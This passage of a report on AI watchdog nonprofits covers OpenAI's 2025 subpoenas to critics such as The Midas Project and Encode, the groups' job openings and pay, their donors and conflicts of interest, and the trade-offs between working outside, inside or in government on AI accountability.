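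OpenAI again said it was "confident" it had complied, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the framework includes no assessment for loss of control. This allegation is stronger than the one in February because it depends much less on interpreting an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI's best remaining defence might be that it assigned the tiers privately and that this was enough.

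### The Tech Oversight Project's polls and press statements

The Tech Oversight Project puts less effort into proving that a company broke a promise than into persuading legislators that voters are angry. Its *News & Updates* includes a survey of voters in Michigan, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, carried out with the polling firm PPP and published on 10 September 2025. It reported that voters in the last three states strongly supported holding big technology companies accountable for the harm their AI data centres do, and opposed new state tax breaks for them.

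The group put out five releases about this survey, one covering all the states and one for each state, so that reporters in places like Madison or St. Paul had a local story. On the same day, it criticized a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies ask the Trump administration for waivers from federal rules, and warned that the bill could weaken children's online protections. Six days later, the Senate held a hearing on chatbots, and the group condemned Google, OpenAI and Meta that same day.

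A poll commissioned by a campaign group should be read with some caution. Respondents lose nothing by agreeing that large companies should be accountable, and answers about tax breaks can change if the question mentions jobs. Nobody has publicly attributed a decision on data centre tax breaks to this survey. If the survey did influence a decision, it probably did so by making a few state legislators nervous, and they would have little reason to say so publicly.

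### OpenAI's subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston was travelling in California when his roommate in Oklahoma messaged him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents. The documents were two 15-page subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), one for Johnston and one for The Midas Project, where he was then the only employee. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home at dinner time that same month, and Encode received one too. Field reported that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October.

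OpenAI issued them as part of its defence against Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival company and had sued to stop the restructuring. Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment and wanted to know whether he was behind its other critics.

The subpoenas went much further than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces the nine requests to Encode. Six concerned Musk, Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three had no such limit:

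- every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

OpenAI demanded the funding and governance material from Johnston and The Midas Project, along with anything about investment in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Its demands to them did not cover SB 53. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of the sources for The OpenAI Files had talked in confidence.

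Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that this raised legitimate questions. He called subpoenas a routine step and said lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, told The Decoder that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors.

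This explanation fits Encode better than The Midas Project, which had filed nothing in the case. Kwon described Johnston's group as one of several that had campaigned against the restructuring, some of them "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied, as Futurism reported, that The Midas Project was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. It therefore started around the time of Musk's first lawsuit, in February 2024, but its first major campaign was against Cognition, and OpenAI has produced no evidence of a link to Musk.

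Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later with several of the subpoenaed groups, noticed that all the recipients he knew of had criticised the restructuring. He thought OpenAI was either fishing for information or trying to intimidate them. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested, more charitably, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with Kwon's reply, which defended the requests instead of apologising for them.

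Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also dissented. He wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He praised Calvin for speaking up and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

The demands mostly petered out. On 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further evidence-gathering about Musk's offer and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Encode formally objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not been in touch since (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Kwon wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed, "and that's that". Lawyers told Johnston that he did not have to produce everything,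 and by late October he had not handed over the full set.

The subpoenas still did damage. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, though neither he nor Johnston reported anyone quitting over it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching the records and fighting the subpoenas would both be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. When Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

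## Jobs, pay, funding and independence

The Midas Project advertised three full-time jobs in the same autumn that insurers turned it down. Johnston had been its only employee in August 2025, so filling all three would have increased its staff from one to four.

### What the jobs involve

The best-paid post was The Midas Project's *Research Specialist*, an investigator who would earn $100,000 to $150,000. The investigator would read company disclosures, legal filings and insiders' accounts, and compare what a company had promised with what it did. The job also involved building timelines of complicated events and tracing financial interests, the kind of work behind the group's tax complaint about OpenAI's directors. The group wanted experience in investigative journalism, policy research or a similar field, and considered experience of opposition research (digging through a political rival's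 record) or filing formal complaints an advantage. It did not ask for a degree or for skill in building or testing AI models.

The Midas Project's *Communications Lead* would earn $80,000 to $150,000 for pitching stories to reporters, writing press releases and opinion pieces, and running the social media accounts. Applicants needed a record of getting stories into the press. They also had to make policy "compelling without sensationalizing", which is probably hard when a finding depends on the meaning of a phrase such as OpenAI's "in conjunction with".

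The programme manager's job, at $80,000 to $130,000, was the least clearly defined. Besides the research, writing and volunteer management described earlier, the advertisement on Effective Altruism New Zealand lists fundraising, reports to funders and a duty to "fill organizational gaps wherever they appear". All three jobs were remote. The group offered up to $1,000 a month towards a family's health insurance and matched pension contributions up to 5% of salary. Applications were due by 15 November 2025.

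By March 2026 SaferAI was looking for a *Research Scientist* specialising in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to work on a contract it had won from the European Commission. The job was to work out, step by step, how an AI model could help someone cause such harm, and to estimate the real danger from a model's scores on standard tests. It also involved regular briefings for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. SaferAI asked for a substantial research background in AI or in these weapons, and offered $65,000 to $90,000 in the United States or up to $80,000 elsewhere. SaferAI says it chose to work on risk modelling because its ratings had shown companies neglecting it, though the job itself is not company rating.

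According to InfluenceWatch, Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, advised Jon Ossoff's campaign for the House of Representatives in 2017 and was communications director for Kyrsten Sinema's Senate campaign in 2018. This background suggests that two years in a campaign press office would probably help an applicant there more than two years of reading system cards.

### How the pay compares

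These salaries can be compared with those in two other job advertisements. The Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit that studies how law should deal with AI, took applications until April 2026 for a one-year post as *(Senior) Research Scholar*. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, took applications until September 2026 for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, who would award grants for safety work. For government, the table uses the published US federal pay scale, at a grade common among experienced policy analysts.

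| Employer and post | Advertised pay, US dollars | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Midas Project, investigator | 100,000–150,000 | Late 2025 |
| The Midas Project, communications | 80,000–150,000 | Late 2025 |
| The Midas Project, programme manager | 80,000–130,000 | Late 2025 |
| SaferAI, research scientist | 65,000–90,000 | Early 2026 |
| Institute for Law & AI, research scholar | 100,000–175,000 | Spring 2026 |
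| US federal government, grade GS-13, Washington | About 121,000–157,000 | 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation, safety grantmaker | 220,000–300,000 | September 2026 |

An investigator at The Midas Project would earn roughly what a federal analyst does. The OpenAI Foundation's salary range for grantmaking starts $70,000 above the top of the investigator's range. Technical staff inside AI companies usually get shares as well, which can be worth more than their salary. SaferAI pays the least, but the gap is smaller than it looks for someone living in Paris, where salaries are generally lower.

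### Who pays

Much of the money that outsiders can trace comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives on the advice of a panel of evaluators. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $34 million in recommended grants. These include $311,000 for SaferAI, of which $111,000 depended on other donors matching it, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, including $170,000 awarded earlier. The fund warns that some recommendations never become grants. Even so, Stein-Perlman had started AI Lab Watch with no funding, and a shortage of money is unlikely to explain why he stopped that September.

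The Midas Project is missing from the 2025 list, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been its largest institutional backer, with $31,000. In late 2024, Johnston described the group's early finances on its Manifund page, *The Midas Project*. The group had started that summer with less than $25,000. By the end of the year it had about $50,000 in the bank or on the way, enough to last roughly twelve months, and Johnston was asking for $119,000 more. He thought $30,000 would be enough to hire a second person.

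Most of the money had come from individuals. Some institutions had told Johnston that the work was hard to support because it was so adversarial, which exposed funders to legal and reputational risk. He also volunteered that the first campaign had a weak record and that the work might turn company staff against safety altogether.

The three jobs advertised in late 2025 would have cost at least $260,000 a year in salaries, more than three times the group's income for 2024. Either the group had found larger donors or Johnston expected it to. The group's page for small donations, also called *The Midas Project*, does not name any large donors. It shows one supporter's appeal, which had raised $490 from five people.

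The Tech Oversight Project draws on a different set of donors. When it started in January 2022, its main funders were the Omidyar Network, which gives away the fortune of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, led by the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes. This information comes from InfluenceWatch, which is hostile to the group and relied on press reports of the launch, and the funders may have changed since. The group also collected small donations through ActBlue, a platform that Democratic campaigns use.

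The Omidyar Network is also one of ten foundations behind Humanity AI, a fund for making AI serve the public. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the fund's first $8 million, in 2026, went to twelve organisations. None of the four watchdogs was among them. The most similar recipients, with $500,000 each, were the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and TechEquity, which wants the technology industry held accountable for its economic effects. The largest grant, $3 million, was for AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is built and used. Humanity AI promised a further $10 million through an open call in summer 2026, to which watchdogs could apply, but its first grants suggest that the foundations were not looking to fund checks on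 safety frameworks.

AI companies also pay for some outside scrutiny. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers set up with philanthropies in late 2023. The fund's grants have paid for tests of AI agents' hacking skills, among other things. The OpenAI Foundation's new programme officer would fund "independent testing and evaluations", according to the job listing. Such money can pay for good research, but accepting it would be awkward for a group that might accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

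### How independent the money is

The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from AI companies and their leaders, and reserves the right to turn down any other gift that might compromise its independence or appear to. This leaves it to judge whether to accept money from investors in AI companies, their well-paid engineers, or the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation is legally separate from the company it controls, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

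The group's donors would be easier to assess if it named them. When a reader asked in 2024 who was behind the project, Johnston answered that public filings would reveal the funding. A charity's tax return shows how much it raised and what it paid its directors, but US law lets the charity remove donors' names from the public copy. A published list of donors would have made it easier to check Johnston's denial that he took Elon Musk's money, and might have given OpenAI less of an excuse to ask.

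Other nonprofits name their large donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to the research group by donor, date and amount, including $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, promises to name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year and allows no donor to review its coverage. A watchdog could reasonably withhold the names of people who give $50 and fear online abuse, while still naming everyone above a similar threshold.

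Some problems would remain even if donors were named. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. So all three scorecards compared earlier come from organisations linked to an Anthropic investor, and all three rank Anthropic first among the companies that they all cover. Readers of the scorecards should know about this uncomfortable coincidence.

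The published record contains no sign that he influenced the results. Twelve evaluators made the 2025 recommendations, although Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. Stein-Perlman wrote some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic, including attacks on its trust and its test results. Readers who suspect SaferAI of favouritism can check its published reasoning. But funders who believe that a careful company should build powerful AI may prefer watchdogs that rank companies by carefulness over watchdogs that think nobody should build it, and published reasoning about scores would not reveal that preference.

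The field is also small, and its critics, funders and commentators overlap. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog is a useful record of OpenAI's subpoena to Encode, was one of three evaluators in the part of Tallinn's round that recommended $504,000 for Encode and nearly all of SaferAI's money. The supporter who raised $490 for The Midas Project wrote that a friend of his runs it. These ties don't imply wrongdoing, but they make praise from people within the field weaker evidence than praise from outsiders.

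SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, mentioned earlier, because it rated G42's framework after helping to write it. Its contract with the European Commission gives it some income that does not depend on a philanthropist or an AI company, but creates a milder problem, since it may make SaferAI slower to complain if the AI Office enforces the law badly.

The Tech Oversight Project's backers have interests of their own. eBay competes with Amazon, one of the group's main targets, and Amazon could fairly point that out. Hughes's connection probably matters less, because he publicly called for Facebook's break-up in 2019, before the group existed.

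### The choice between outside, inside and government

The first argument for joining a company is influence. OpenAI's Preparedness team measures what new models can do and works on the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. Someone on that team can see a dangerous result before release and perhaps fix it the same week. The Midas Project spent much of 2026 arguing from documents about whether certain safeguards existed, when people inside OpenAI could have looked up the answer.

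Stein-Perlman accepts this argument even for companies he thinks badly of. In July 2025, while criticising xAI for releasing Grok 4 without dangerous capability evaluations, he wrote that safety people should not refuse to work there. He thought it "great" for some people to do safety work at careless companies that were likely to be among the first to build very powerful AI. This makes sense, because a careful person makes more difference at a company that has few of them. But he added that the hope of making a difference from inside had failed for many of OpenAI's safety staff.

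An employee's influence lasts only as long as the employer keeps supplying the resources, as the case of one OpenAI team shows. In July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, an effort to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Most people took this to mean that the new Superalignment team would get the computing power. According to Stein-Perlman, the team did not get that share, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. After rereading the announcement, Stein-Perlman conceded that OpenAI had not literally promised the computing power to the team, but he still thought the company had broken the spirit of the promise.

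In *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Johnston argues for outside work on the grounds that transparency matters most while nobody has a technical solution to AI safety. He thinks public pressure can change how companies behave, even when they are far larger than the group applying it. This is plausible, but more examples of companies that had changed would make it more persuasive.

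Insiders know more than watchdog staff but are less free to speak. OpenAI once had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, with their shares at risk. In 2024 it promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares (those an employee has already earned), whatever they had signed. Senators then asked whether it would also stop penalising critics in other ways, such as excluding them from the private sales where staff can sell their shares. OpenAI replied only that it had never cancelled any shares. Stein-Perlman doubted that the company would exclude people, but the unclear answer gave former staff reason to worry. Watchdog staff have no such shares to lose, though their funders may influence what they say.

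Government staff can have both information and power, but they can seldom speak freely. A regulator's investigator may read contracts that The Midas Project can only guess at, but she usually cannot publish what she finds, and an elected official may drop the case. Government work is steadier than nonprofit work, but it is not guaranteed, as the mass dismissals of US federal staff in 2025 showed.

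A nonprofit job can end because funding runs out, even when the work is going well. CARMA, a small nonprofit that works on AI risk, was unusually candid about this when it advertised for a *Public Security Policy Researcher*. It hoped the job would last, but said that keeping it going beyond nine months would "require winning more grants". When SaferAI advertised for a *Chief Operating Officer* in 2025, the duties included forecasting how long its money would last. Grants also arrive slowly, which is a problem for a group with nine months of cash. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took applications for its main 2026 round until April and expected to announce the results in September.

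Legal risk is also more personal for people who work outside AI companies. A company that receives a subpoena has lawyers on staff. Johnston received one at home, naming both him and his group, and afterwards could not buy insurance.

The effect on later employment is the hardest to judge, because there is almost no evidence. The OpenAI Foundation said it would like its grantmaker to have existing relationships with company safety teams, and spending a few years accusing those teams' employers of lawbreaking may make such relationships harder to form. Moving into journalism, law or politics is probably easier, since they use the same skills. In one encouraging case, J.B. Branch, who leads advocacy on AI accountability at the consumer group Public Citizen, won a place on a competitive fellowship in 2026 alongside two former White House cybersecurity officials.

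### Ways in

That fellowship is for people developing AI safety proposals for the US government, and it is too competitive to be a good first plan. The Federation of American Scientists chose eight fellows from 3,700 applicants, or about one in 460 (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). Several already had a decade or more of government service, although one was still a master's student. For people drawn to investigative work, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, another of Tallinn's grantees, runs a fellowship that places reporters in newsrooms.

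Volunteering is much easier to arrange. In November 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still listed a volunteer research and fact-checking role at The Midas Project that took a few hours or more. Fact-checking is a better choice than research for someone who wants a job later, because it teaches how findings turn out to be wrong.

A sample analysis probably helps a candidate most, and it needs no one's permission. The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers is a good model because it depends on one checkable promise. A candidate can start with a company's safety framework and its latest system card, and copy out a promise specific enough that a breach could be shown. Companies rewrite their frameworks, so the analysis needs to record which version was in force on the day of the release. The candidate can then look for evidence, and write the company's best reply before writing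 the accusation. A finding that the company kept its promise is still worth publishing. Two or three pages are enough. The analysis is also decent practice for SaferAI's hiring process, which consists of a screening call, a paid test and then three days of paid work with the team.

An applicant who gets as far as an offer should ask some questions in return:

- How many months of salaries are in the bank, and how much of the income comes from the largest donor?
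- Do any major donors, board members or close relatives of staff hold shares in an AI company, and does the organisation publish that?
- If a company subpoenas or sues an employee personally, who pays for the lawyer? Does the insurance cover disputes with AI companies, and does it continue after the employee leaves?
- Does the company under investigation see the findings before publication, and who decides whether its objections are good enough to stop them?
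- When did the organisation last correct a mistake, and where did it publish the correction?
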